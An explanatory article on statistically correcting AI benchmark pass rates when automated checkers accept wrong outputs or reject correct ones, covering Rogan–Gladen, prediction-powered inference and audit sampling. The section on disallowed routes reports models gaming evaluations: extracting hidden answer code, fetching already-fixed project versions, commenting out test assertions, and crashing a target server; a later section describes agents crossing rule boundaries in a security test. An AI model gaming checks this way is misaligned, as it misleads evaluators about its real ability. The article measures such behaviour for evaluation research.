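# Adjusting Benchmark Pass Rates for Wrong Answers That the Checker Accepts

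## What a pass rate measures when the checker can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a checker, an automatic procedure for deciding whether an AI system has done each one. The system makes one or more attempts at a task, and each attempt ends in an output, such as a program, a number, a paragraph of text or a changed database record. The checker marks each output as pass or fail, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. When a developer reports that a model scores 80% on a benchmark, the 80% is usually a pass rate. A guide for engineers from the AI developer Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial" and a checker a "grader".

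Benchmark builders automate grading because expert reviewers are slow and expensive, and a single evaluation can produce thousands of outputs. But automated checkers accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. A pass rate is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. It equals the share that are correct only if the checker makes no mistakes or if its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out.

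### Four kinds of checker

Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, grades answers with unit tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the agent (a model that can use tools over many steps) receives a reported problem from a public Python project and writes a patch, which passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. A patch can still pass if it mishandles a case that no test covers.

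Answer matching compares a short answer with a stored one. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents that operate websites, first normalizes character encoding and numeral format. It then accepts an answer that contains an expected value and none of the alternatives on an exclusion list. Without the exclusion list, an agent could hedge by naming several candidates. In mathematics, matchers commonly check only the final answer, so a solution with a flawed derivation passes if its final answer is right. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studies this weakness.

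A state check grades an agent by what it changed rather than what it wrote. For each of its 507 business-workflow cases, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a "golden" state, regardless of the order of the agent's steps. Thirty of the cases also have a written criterion for behavior the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent kept a hotel classification confidential. State checks are prone to passing agents that did no work. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the right response to some requests is to refuse them and leave the database alone. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

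The remaining kind of checker is a language-model judge, a second model that reads the question, the reference answer and the output, then returns a grade. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to grade each output as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper warns that weaker judges may mark long wrong answers as correct.

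### Checker verdict against reference judgement

Calling a checker wrong requires a more trusted verdict, known as the reference judgement. This may come from an expert reviewer, a much larger test suite, or the official judging system of a programming contest. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

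Medicine met the same problem long ago with screening tests, and its vocabulary fits benchmarks well. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that medical authors increasingly write "reference standard" where they used to write "gold standard", because the standard can itself be faulty. The same caution applies to a reviewer reading a model's code. Once both verdicts exist for a set of outputs, every output falls into one of four cells:

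| | Reference judgement: correct | Reference judgement: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | A: rightly accepted | B: wrongly accepted |
| **Checker rejects** | C: wrongly rejected | D: rightly rejected |

Three error rates come out of this table, and the whole difference between them is in what one divides by.

- The *false acceptance rate* is B / (B + D): of the outputs that are wrong, the share that the checker accepts. Its complement, D / (B + D), is the checker's *specificity*.
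- The *false rejection rate* is C / (A + C): of the outputs that are correct, the share that the checker rejects. Its complement is the *sensitivity*.
- The *false discovery rate* is B / (A + B): of the outputs that the checker accepts, the share that are wrong. Its complement is the *precision*, which medical writers call the positive predictive value.

The false acceptance rate describes the checker, as the share of wrong outputs it accepts. How far to trust a pass depends instead on the false discovery rate, which is the share of passes that are wrong. Trevethan attributes the confusion between sensitivity and predictive value to a logical error called "confusion of the inverse". For example, a dog is likely to have four legs, but an animal with four legs is not therefore likely to be a dog. Similarly, if nearly all outputs are wrong, many of the passes can be wrong even when the checker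 rejects nearly all wrong outputs.

False rejections are common, though they get less attention than false acceptances. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the tests from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, on solutions already known to be correct. At least some of those solutions failed on 35 of 122 problems, partly because a program had generated many of the test inputs by altering existing ones, and some of the altered inputs broke the rules of the problem. Answer matchers also reject correct answers over trivial differences. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grading penalised "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after engineers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, so the checker does not account for the whole increase.

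### A thousand attempts

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 300 are correct. The checker accepts 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 285 correct attempts and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, 355 in all, so the pass rate is 35.5% when the true rate is 30%.

If a stronger model gets 800 of 1,000 attempts right, the same checker accepts 760 of the correct outputs and 20 of the 200 wrong ones. The pass rate is then 78%, which is below the true success rate of 80%.

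| | 300 of 1,000 correct | 800 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepted (A) | 285 | 760 |
| Wrongly accepted (B) | 70 | 20 |
| Wrongly rejected (C) | 15 | 40 |
| Rightly rejected (D) | 630 | 180 |
| Pass rate | 35.5% | 78% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | 19.7% | 2.6% |
| Wrongly accepted, as a share of all attempts | 7% | 2% |

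As the last row shows, wrong acceptances add 7 percentage points to the weaker model's pass rate and wrong rejections subtract 1.5, which leaves it 5.5 points too high. For the stronger model, wrong acceptances add 2 points and wrong rejections subtract 4, which leaves its pass rate 2 points too low.

In general, if θ is the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the expected pass rate *p* is

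$$p = \theta(1 - r) + (1 - \theta)a$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an equivalent expression for language-model judges and solve it for θ to get a corrected score. They also show that the pass rate is too high when θ is below *a* / (*a* + *r*) and too low when θ is above it. This threshold is two thirds in the thousand-attempt example and 75% for their example judge, which accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Accepting wrong answers is therefore mainly a concern for hard benchmarks and weak models, where wrong answers are common.

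An imperfect checker also narrows the gap between models' scores, even when it has the same error rates for both. The two models in the table differ by 50 points in true accuracy but by only 42.5 points in pass rate.

The false discovery rate changes most, falling from 19.7% to 2.6% with the same checker. On a harder benchmark, with only 100 correct attempts in 1,000, the pass rate would be 18.5% and nearly half of the accepted outputs would be wrong. Clinicians know this effect from rare diseases. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* works through a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The share of positive results that are right drops from 82% when half of the people tested have the condition to 19% when 5% have it. The paper concludes that predictive values can't be used to compare two tests unless the populations are similar. Likewise,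 a false discovery rate measured on one model's passes is a poor guide to the rate for a much better or much worse model.

Medical textbooks usually treat sensitivity and specificity as stable. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as "generally considered stable for a given test", while predictive values vary with how common the condition is. The table makes the same assumption by holding the 10% and 5% rates fixed across both models. The assumption may not hold for real checkers, and Trevethan warns against regarding any of these figures as a fixed attribute of a test.

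Repeated attempts make false acceptance worse. Many benchmarks report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts passes. If a model cannot do a task at all, the checker accepts 10% of wrong outputs, and the errors are independent, ten attempts produce at least one acceptance 65% of the time. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true figure is probably lower, but the effect still appears in data. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) looked for faulty reasoning behind right final answers on MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems. On average, about 8% of the samples with a right final answer had faulty reasoning. For problems that counted as solved only because a single one of 256 samples had the right answer, the estimate was 30%. Removing such cases lowered the model's pass@256 score from 84.5% to an estimated value above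 68%.

### What publications call the "false positive rate"

In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that a test marks positive. If a pass counts as a positive, this is the false acceptance rate. Some papers on AI evaluation use this standard definition. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) defines the rate as the fraction of incorrect solutions that pass all tests, and reports that extra tests reduced the mean from 8.27% to 2.11%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also divides by the number of items whose ground-truth label is negative.

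Other papers divide the wrong accepted outputs by all accepted outputs, which gives the false discovery rate. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, examined one test-passing program from a model for each of 50 problems. It reports a "false positive rate" of 4% for the finished dataset, 30% for the older benchmark HumanEval and 60% for another benchmark, APPS. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 test-passing patches to the official judge of the programming site LeetCode. The judge rejected 4, which the paper calls a false positive rate of 1.85%. This denominator is narrower than all accepted outputs because the sample included only passing patches that differed from the known solution.

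METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the oddest definition. It had software maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and an appendix to that work defines the "false positive rate" as the share of passing patches that the maintainers would merge. The denominator is again the accepted outputs. But taken literally, this definition gives the precision, the share of passes that were good, and the error rate is one minus that share.

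Error rates can also be calculated as a share of all verdicts. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 verdicts by a language-model judge, with 4% false positives and 1% false negatives. These look like shares of all 100 verdicts, though the paper does not specify the denominator. If so, the 4% measures the same thing as the 7% in the thousand-attempt example.

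So one checker and one set of outputs can yield a "false positive rate" of 10%, 19.7% or 7%, depending on the denominator. The gap can be much wider. For a model that solves 5% of its tasks, a false acceptance rate of 2.11% would mean that about 29% of the accepted outputs were wrong, even if the checker never rejected a correct one. Anyone who puts a published rate into a formula has to find out first which denominator it uses.

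### Wrong outputs, disallowed routes and substandard work

The numerator causes trouble too, because people object to an accepted output on grounds other than its being wrong.

Sometimes a model produces the right output by a method that the task did not allow. METR (2026), in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or adopting strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. An answer copied from that code is presumably correct, so it belongs in cell A of the table, and no additional test will move it out. Someone has to read the transcript, the record of what the model did, to detect the cheating. Evaluators must then choose how to count such runs. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes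 half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twenty times longer when the cheating runs were counted as successes than when they were counted as failures.

"Cheating" also covers outputs that are simply wrong. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, searched their centre's evaluation logs and sorted the cheating they found into "solution contamination", where a model obtains information that reveals the solution, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, some models fetched a newer version of the project that already contained the fix (at least 0.1% of logs), and others commented out the assertion checks so that the tests would pass (at least 0.2%). A patch taken from the newer version may well be correct, but one that only silences the assertions is wrong, and accepting it is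 an ordinary false acceptance in cell B. On the centre's internal version of CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, at least 4.8% of logs showed a model succeeding by crashing the target server with a generic attack when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability. This is a wrong output if the task is taken to be exploiting the flaw, and a disallowed route if it is taken to be bringing the server down.

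Work can also do what the task asked and still fall below a professional standard. When METR's maintainers rejected a patch, they chose among three reasons: it failed at its core function, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two faults make a patch wrong, but a maintainer may also reject a patch that solves the problem because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. Counting all three as checker error includes quality faults that the unit tests never tested for.

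Whether an output is wrong or only substandard depends on what the task required, and a reviewer has to settle that before looking at any outputs. Faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer makes the output substandard if the task was to find a number, but wrong if the task was to write a proof. The AlphaCode paper separately counts "slow positives", programs that compute the right results but exceed the contest's limits on time or memory. One could fairly call those programs wrong, since the limits are part of the contest problem. Doing so greatly changes the result on the finished CodeContests dataset, where 4% of the 50 accepted programs that the researchers examined were incorrect, and 46% were either incorrect or too slow.

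## Correcting the pass rate by formula

An evaluator who knows how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones can use the pass rate to estimate the share of attempts that are correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, to estimate how many people in a population have a disease when the screening test misses some of the sick and flags some of the healthy. On a benchmark, correct attempts correspond to sick people.

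### Solving for the true rate

The derivation starts from the expected pass rate given earlier, *p* = θ(1 − *r*) + (1 − θ)*a*, where θ is the true rate, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate. Collecting the terms in θ gives

$$p = a + \theta(1 - a - r)$$

So the pass rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, from *a* when every attempt is wrong to 1 − *r* when every attempt is correct. Subtracting *a* and dividing by the slope gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

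$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - r}$$

The subtraction removes the pass rate that a model with no correct attempts would get. The division then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. For the weaker model in the thousand-attempt example, (0.355 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.30. For the stronger one, (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.80. The formula lowers the weaker model's score and raises the stronger model's because their true rates lie on either side of the switch point, *a* / (*a* + *r*), which is two thirds in this example. Close to the switch point, the correction changes very little.

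The denominator equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a checker that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate. Most problems with the correction occur when *J* is small.

The formula needs the false acceptance rate. Using the false discovery rate of 19.7% instead would give a corrected pass rate of 21% for the weaker model, when the true rate is 30%. Auditing only accepted outputs gives the false discovery rate but not the false acceptance rate, so this correction also needs reference judgements on rejected outputs.

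### The margin of error

Nobody knows *a* and *r* exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a calibration set, and the uncertainty of those estimates carries over into the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues give the variance. They wrote for language-model judges, but the algebra holds for any checker with a pass-or-fail verdict. With *n* attempts, and a calibration set of *m*₀ wrong and *m*₁ correct outputs, it is

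$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(1 - a - r)^2}$$

Each term in the numerator is the sampling variance of one estimate, weighted by how strongly that estimate affects the corrected rate. An error in *a* matters most when most attempts are wrong, and an error in *r* matters most when most attempts are correct.

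Suppose the evaluator estimated the 95% sensitivity from 100 correct outputs and the 90% specificity from 100 wrong ones. For the weaker model, the three terms are 0.000229, 0.000441 and 0.000043, which sum to 0.000713. Dividing by 0.85² gives a variance of 0.000986 and a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 95% interval is 30% ± 6.2 points. The raw score's interval, 35.5% ± 3.0 points, is about half as wide but excludes the true rate.

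More attempts would hardly narrow the margin. Even unlimited attempts with the same 200 labels would only reduce it to ± 5.1 points, because more than half of the variance comes from estimating the false acceptance rate.

The plain formula fails on small calibration sets. If a checker accepts none of 20 wrong outputs, the estimate of *a* is zero and so is its variance term, as though 20 outputs had proved the checker infallible. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 in a veterinary journal. It pretends that each group of calibration outputs contained one more success and one more failure, and that the attempts contained about two more of each (1.92 for a 95% interval). The evaluator recomputes everything from these padded counts and moves the centre of the interval by

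$$d = 2z^2\left[\hat\theta\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1} - (1-\hat\theta)\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0}\right]$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Anything below 0 or above 1 is cut off. In the example the specificity becomes 91/102 and the sensitivity 96/102, *d* is −0.4 points, and the interval runs from 22.9% to 35.7% where the plain one ran from 23.8% to 36.2%.

Lee and colleagues simulated the correction for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 attempts and 200 labels. They tested 21 true pass rates with 10,000 repetitions. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 rates. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

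### Which outputs to label

Since the two error rates contribute unequally, an even split of the labels wastes some of them. For a checker with low error rates, Lee and colleagues derive the split that gives the shortest interval:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{a}{r}}$$

At a pass rate of 35.5%, with *a* twice as large as *r*, the ratio of wrong to correct outputs to label is 2.57. Out of 200 labels, 144 should therefore go to wrong outputs and 56 to correct ones, which narrows the margin from ± 6.2 to ± 5.7 points. The rule requires *a* and *r* in advance, and the suggested way to estimate them is a pilot with, for example, ten outputs of each kind. Ten is very few, because a checker that rejects 5% of correct outputs will reject none of the ten in 60% of pilots.

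The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because a reviewer does not know whether an output is correct until after labelling it. It suits evaluators who build a calibration set from outputs whose status they already know. A random sample of 200 of the weaker model's outputs will contain about 140 wrong and 60 correct, which is nearly the recommended split anyway.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether the checker is worth using when 200 human labels are available. The 200 random labels alone would give 30% ± 6.4 points, so adding a thousand checker verdicts and applying the Rogan–Gladen formula improves the margin by less than a point. Even with unlimited attempts, a checker with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before the corrected estimate can beat the labels alone, and then only for true rates near 50%. The paper tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot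 Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of answers to instructions.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method gets more out of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not estimate the two error rates. It measures by how much the checker's verdicts exceed the reference judgements on average in the calibration set, and subtracts that excess from the pass rate:

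$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here ŷ is 1 for a pass and *y* is 1 for a correct output. Among 200 random outputs from the weaker model, the checker would wrongly accept about 14 and wrongly reject about 3. The difference of about 11 in 200 inflates the pass rate by 5.5 points, so the corrected rate is 35.5 − 5.5 = 30%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the share of correct outputs in the calibration set, ȳ, and uses the checker only to adjust it:

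$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\mathrm{cal}})$$

The last term is the pass rate within the calibration set, and λ sets how much weight the checker gets. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the pass rate from the labels alone. The evaluator picks the λ that minimises the variance, which is λ ≈ 0.65 in the example.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect checker that is better than chance, provided the calibration outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest variance that any standard estimator can have. Their formulas give these margins for the weaker model, with 1,000 attempts and 200 further outputs labelled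 at random:

| Estimate | Expected value | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 35.5% | ± 3.0 points |
| The 200 labels alone | 30% | ± 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ± 5.7 points |
| PPI | 30% | ± 5.0 points |
| PPI++ | 30% | ± 4.3 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse because it uses the calibration set only to estimate the checker's error rates. When that set is a random sample, its share of correct outputs is also an estimate of the true pass rate, which Rogan–Gladen does not use.

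The gap is far larger with a weak judge. Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated the human vote as the truth. They labelled a random 10% for calibration, repeated the split 1,000 times and computed 90% intervals. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. On a 100-point scale, PPI++ intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide, PPI intervals 35 to 44, and Rogan–Gladen intervals 76 to 96.

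### When the labels come from a different model

These results give no reason to choose Rogan–Gladen, but they depend on the calibration outputs resembling the outputs under evaluation, and Lee and colleagues argue that in practice they often don't. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators collect them once and reuse them for new models with different true pass rates. Lee and colleagues show that when the true pass rate changes but the checker's error rates stay the same, Rogan–Gladen remains valid and PPI doesn't.

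Suppose the evaluator labels only the outputs of the weaker model from the thousand-attempt example, then scores the stronger model, whose pass rate is 78% and true rate 80%. Rogan–Gladen returns 80%. PPI subtracts the weaker model's excess of 5.5 points and returns 72.5%, which is worse than no correction. If λ stays at 0.65, PPI++ does even worse, because it starts from the weaker model's true rate of 30% and reaches only about 58%.

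Chen and colleagues do not dispute this, since they leave differences between calibration and test data to future work. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) accepts the algebra but doubts the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues defend that assumption, arguing that evaluators use the same judge and prompt for both. Fiedler objects that a judge can treat different models' answers differently, and Lee and colleagues concede in their limitations that answer length or style could have this effect.

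Fiedler also proves that if the labels come from model C and the score is for model A, PPI++ is unbiased only when λ = 1/*J*, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In the example, 0.30 + (0.78 − 0.355) / 0.85 = 0.80. The main choice is therefore how to spend the labeling budget. Buying new labels for every model allows the use of PPI++, while sharing one set requires Rogan–Gladen and risks bias if error rates are not constant.

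To see how that bet turns out, Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. A random third of the questions served for calibration. The shared version of Rogan–Gladen took its error rates from Qwen's outputs only. With Mistral Large as the judge, these were the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

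| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The raw scores also put Gemma behind, and the correction widened the gap. In mathematics, the judge's *J* did not differ detectably between the two models (the interval for the difference included zero), but the shared correction still produced a false gap with an interval that excluded zero.

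In biology, PPI++ corrected the pass rate in the right direction but went too far, and its interval narrowly excludes the true pass rate. A sample of calibration questions that was unrepresentative by chance may have caused this, since PPI++ relies heavily on the labels when the judge is poor. With the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, PPI++ gave nearly the same overestimate from the same questions.

If an evaluator can get labels for each model, the evidence favours PPI++. Without them, Rogan–Gladen is the only one of these methods supported by a valid argument, and its premise needs to be checked on at least some outputs from each model. Fiedler points out that this check requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

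### Estimates below zero and denominators near zero

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative when the pass rate is below the estimated false acceptance rate, and it exceeds 100% when the pass rate is above the estimated sensitivity. Either can happen by chance alone. For example, if a model gets 2% of a hard benchmark right, with the usual checker and 100 labels of each kind, the expected pass rate is 11.7% and the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 points. The corrected rate will then be negative about 30% of the time.

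A negative estimate can also mean that the false acceptance rate is wrong for this model, and an estimate far below zero is good evidence of that. Most users replace negative values with 0%. This keeps impossible numbers out of a results table, but it hides that evidence and makes the average estimate for very weak models too high. It would be better to report the negative value as well.

A small denominator is a worse problem. As *J* approaches zero, the pass rate depends less and less on the true rate, and the formula divides one small, noisy number by another. Fiedler found that when Mistral Large checked Gemma 3's answers to the biology questions, *J* was only 0.09. With Gemma's own labels, the Rogan–Gladen interval for its accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. On law questions, with a *J* of 0.14, a model whose true accuracy was 33.4% had a raw score of 72.3%, and Rogan–Gladen gave 1.9%. PPI++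 came closer, at 36.7%, because λ moves towards zero when the checker is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

A small *J* also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the error rates. If the true false acceptance rate is 12% and the evaluator uses 10%, the corrected pass rate for a model with 30% correct attempts is 1.6 points too high when *J* is 0.85, and 4.7 points too high when *J* is 0.3. In one of Fiedler's simulations, *J* was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores.

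Even with a good checker, correction can increase the typical error. Fiedler credits this finding to Greiner, who reported it for disease surveys in 2003. In the thousand-attempt example, the stronger model's raw score is 2 points too low and has a small sampling error, for a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.4 points. Correcting it with 100 labels of each kind removes nearly all the systematic error but raises the typical error to 2.7 points. Near the switch point, then, the main reason to correct is to get an interval that contains the true pass rate as often as stated, rather than a more accurate score.

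Fiedler asks evaluators to publish the sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals next to any corrected score, and to state whether the labels came from the model under evaluation. When *J* is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favorable result.

### Two uses in 2026

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses the correction to measure how often AI agents break the rules of a security test. In each of 30 tasks, the agent must recover a secret string that it can reach only by crossing a boundary set in its instructions, so an agent that submits the string must have broken the rules. A language-model judge reads the records of all the other runs and flags violations. In the correction, a flag takes the place of a pass, so the false acceptance rate is the share of rule-abiding runs that the judge flags.

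The researchers corrected only the part that depended on the judge. If *v* is the share of runs with a proven violation and *q* the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged, the adjusted violation rate is

$$v + (1 - v)\,\frac{q - a}{1 - a - r}$$

To estimate *a* and *r*, one expert labelled 100 of the remaining runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had not, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert agreed with 36 of the 50 flags and found no violation that the judge had missed. Reweighted to the real proportion of flagged runs, these labels gave the judge a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, *v* was 9.4% and *q* was 22.7%. The adjustment raised its adherence, the share of runs without a violation, from 70.0% to 77.4%. Across the eight models, the increase ranged from 3.7 to 8.9 points, and their ranking did not change.

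Caldwell and colleagues report the unadjusted figures as their main result and the adjusted ones as a sensitivity analysis, which checks how far the result moves under another assumption. Their findings support this caution. For a model called Trinity Large Thinking, the judge flagged 9.3% of the remaining runs, less than the 9.5% that false flags alone would produce. The formula then gives a negative number of further violations, which the researchers set to zero, so the model's adjusted adherence of 95.6% counts only the proven violations against it. On an earlier set of 100 runs that five people had labelled, the same judge had a specificity of only 65.4%. With that figure in the formula, six of the eight models would have had a negative estimate.

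Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, were in a better position. SALUS looks for mistakes in benchmarks where a model must translate a question into SQL, the standard database query language. Four language models each write a query for a task, and the system uses their disagreements with the benchmark's reference answer, along with other signals, to decide whether that answer is wrong. The outputs being tested are therefore the reference answers themselves.

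The researchers ran SALUS on every task in the development sets of two such benchmarks, BIRD and Spider. For each version, they also had people check a random sample of 200 tasks and measured SALUS's error rates on that sample. The calibration and test data therefore came from the same source.

| | Share flagged | Sensitivity | False flags among sound answers | Corrected share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
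| BIRD, earlier version | 42.8% | 91% | 11% | 39% (33% to 45%) |
| BIRD, November 2025 | 37.2% | 86% | 9% | 37% (30% to 43%) |
| Spider | 31.4% | 93% | 9% | 27% (21% to 33%) |

The correction barely changed the figure for the November 2025 version of BIRD. Its switch point is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.14), or 39%, so at a true rate near 37% the false flags and missed errors almost cancel. The automated system also added little precision. In the earlier BIRD sample, people found 68 wrong answers among the 200, which by itself gives 34% ± 6.6 points. After SALUS had processed all 1,534 tasks, the margin was still about 6 points. PPI suits this design, and on the same counts it gives about 38% with a margin near 5 points.

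Zhou and colleagues then estimated how a 37% error rate affects BIRD's leaderboard. They assumed that correcting any faulty task could move the gap between two systems by the maximum amount, in either direction and independently of the other tasks. Under that assumption, a gap of less than 5.09 points is not reliable at the 95% level, and the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, because similar systems tend to gain or lose on the same tasks. The 37% is the share of reference answers that are faulty, not a false acceptance rate. A wrong reference answer can make the checker reject a correct query, accept a wrong one, or do both for different systems, so correcting a system's BIRD score would still require labels on that system's own queries.

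## How many accepted outputs to audit

An evaluator who labels each model's own outputs can correct the pass rate without knowing the checker's error rates. It is enough to review a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the failures, then apply what the reviewers find to the whole run:

$$\hat\theta = p\,c + (1-p)\,u$$

Here *p* is the pass rate, *c* is the share of audited passes that reviewers confirm, and *u* is the share of audited failures that they overturn.

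Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks once each and 400 of them pass. Reviewers find that 15 of 100 audited passes are wrong and that 2 of 50 audited failures are right. The corrected pass rate is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 68.8%. Removing the wrong passes lowers the raw 80% by 12 points, and counting the correct answers that the checker rejected adds back 0.8 points.

With a simple random sample of the run, this estimate is algebraically the same as PPI++ with λ set to *c* − *u*, the best weight in that case, so using the simpler arithmetic loses no precision.

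### The interval

The uncertainty comes from the outputs that nobody reviewed. With *m*₁ of *N*₁ passes and *m*₀ of *N*₀ failures audited, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx p^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_1}\left(1-\frac{m_1}{N_1}\right) + (1-p)^2\,\frac{u(1-u)}{m_0}\left(1-\frac{m_0}{N_0}\right)$$

The factors in large brackets are finite population corrections, which shrink as the audit covers more of the run and reach zero when it covers all of it. In the example, the two terms are 0.000612 and 0.000015, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is 68.8% ± 4.9 points, or 63.9% to 73.7%.

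That interval describes how many of these 500 tasks the model solved. Evaluators often want to know how well the model does on tasks of this kind, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite population of possible questions. The choice of tasks then adds a variance of θ(1 − θ)/500, which widens the margin to ± 6.4 points. Even auditing every accepted output would leave a margin of ± 4.1 points. Both intervals are legitimate, but a claim about the model's general ability should use the wider one.

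Reviewing 50 failures seems worth a margin 0.6 of a point wider, even though nearly all the audit's variance comes from the passes. The variance is lowest when each group's share of the reviews is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. For 150 reviews, that means 132 passes and 18 failures, which narrows the first margin from ± 4.9 to ± 4.3 points. But if 4 of the 100 failures are really right, a sample of 18 will miss all four about 45% of the time, and the formula will then treat the failures as error-free. A sample of 50 will miss all four only 6% of the time.

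### Why an audit of passes is not enough

Many audits cover only accepted outputs, because only those can be wrong acceptances. Such an audit gives the false discovery rate (15% in the example) but not the false acceptance rate, which also depends on how many wrong outputs the checker rejected.

In the example, about 60 of the 400 passes and 96 of the 100 failures are wrong, so the false acceptance rate is 60/156, or 38%. Without the audit of failures, the number of wrong failures could be anything from 0 to 100. The false acceptance rate could then be anywhere from 37.5% to 100%, and the corrected pass rate anywhere from 68% to 88%, even before accounting for sampling error. The audit of passes establishes only the lower end of the pass rate range, which is the share of attempts that were both accepted and right.

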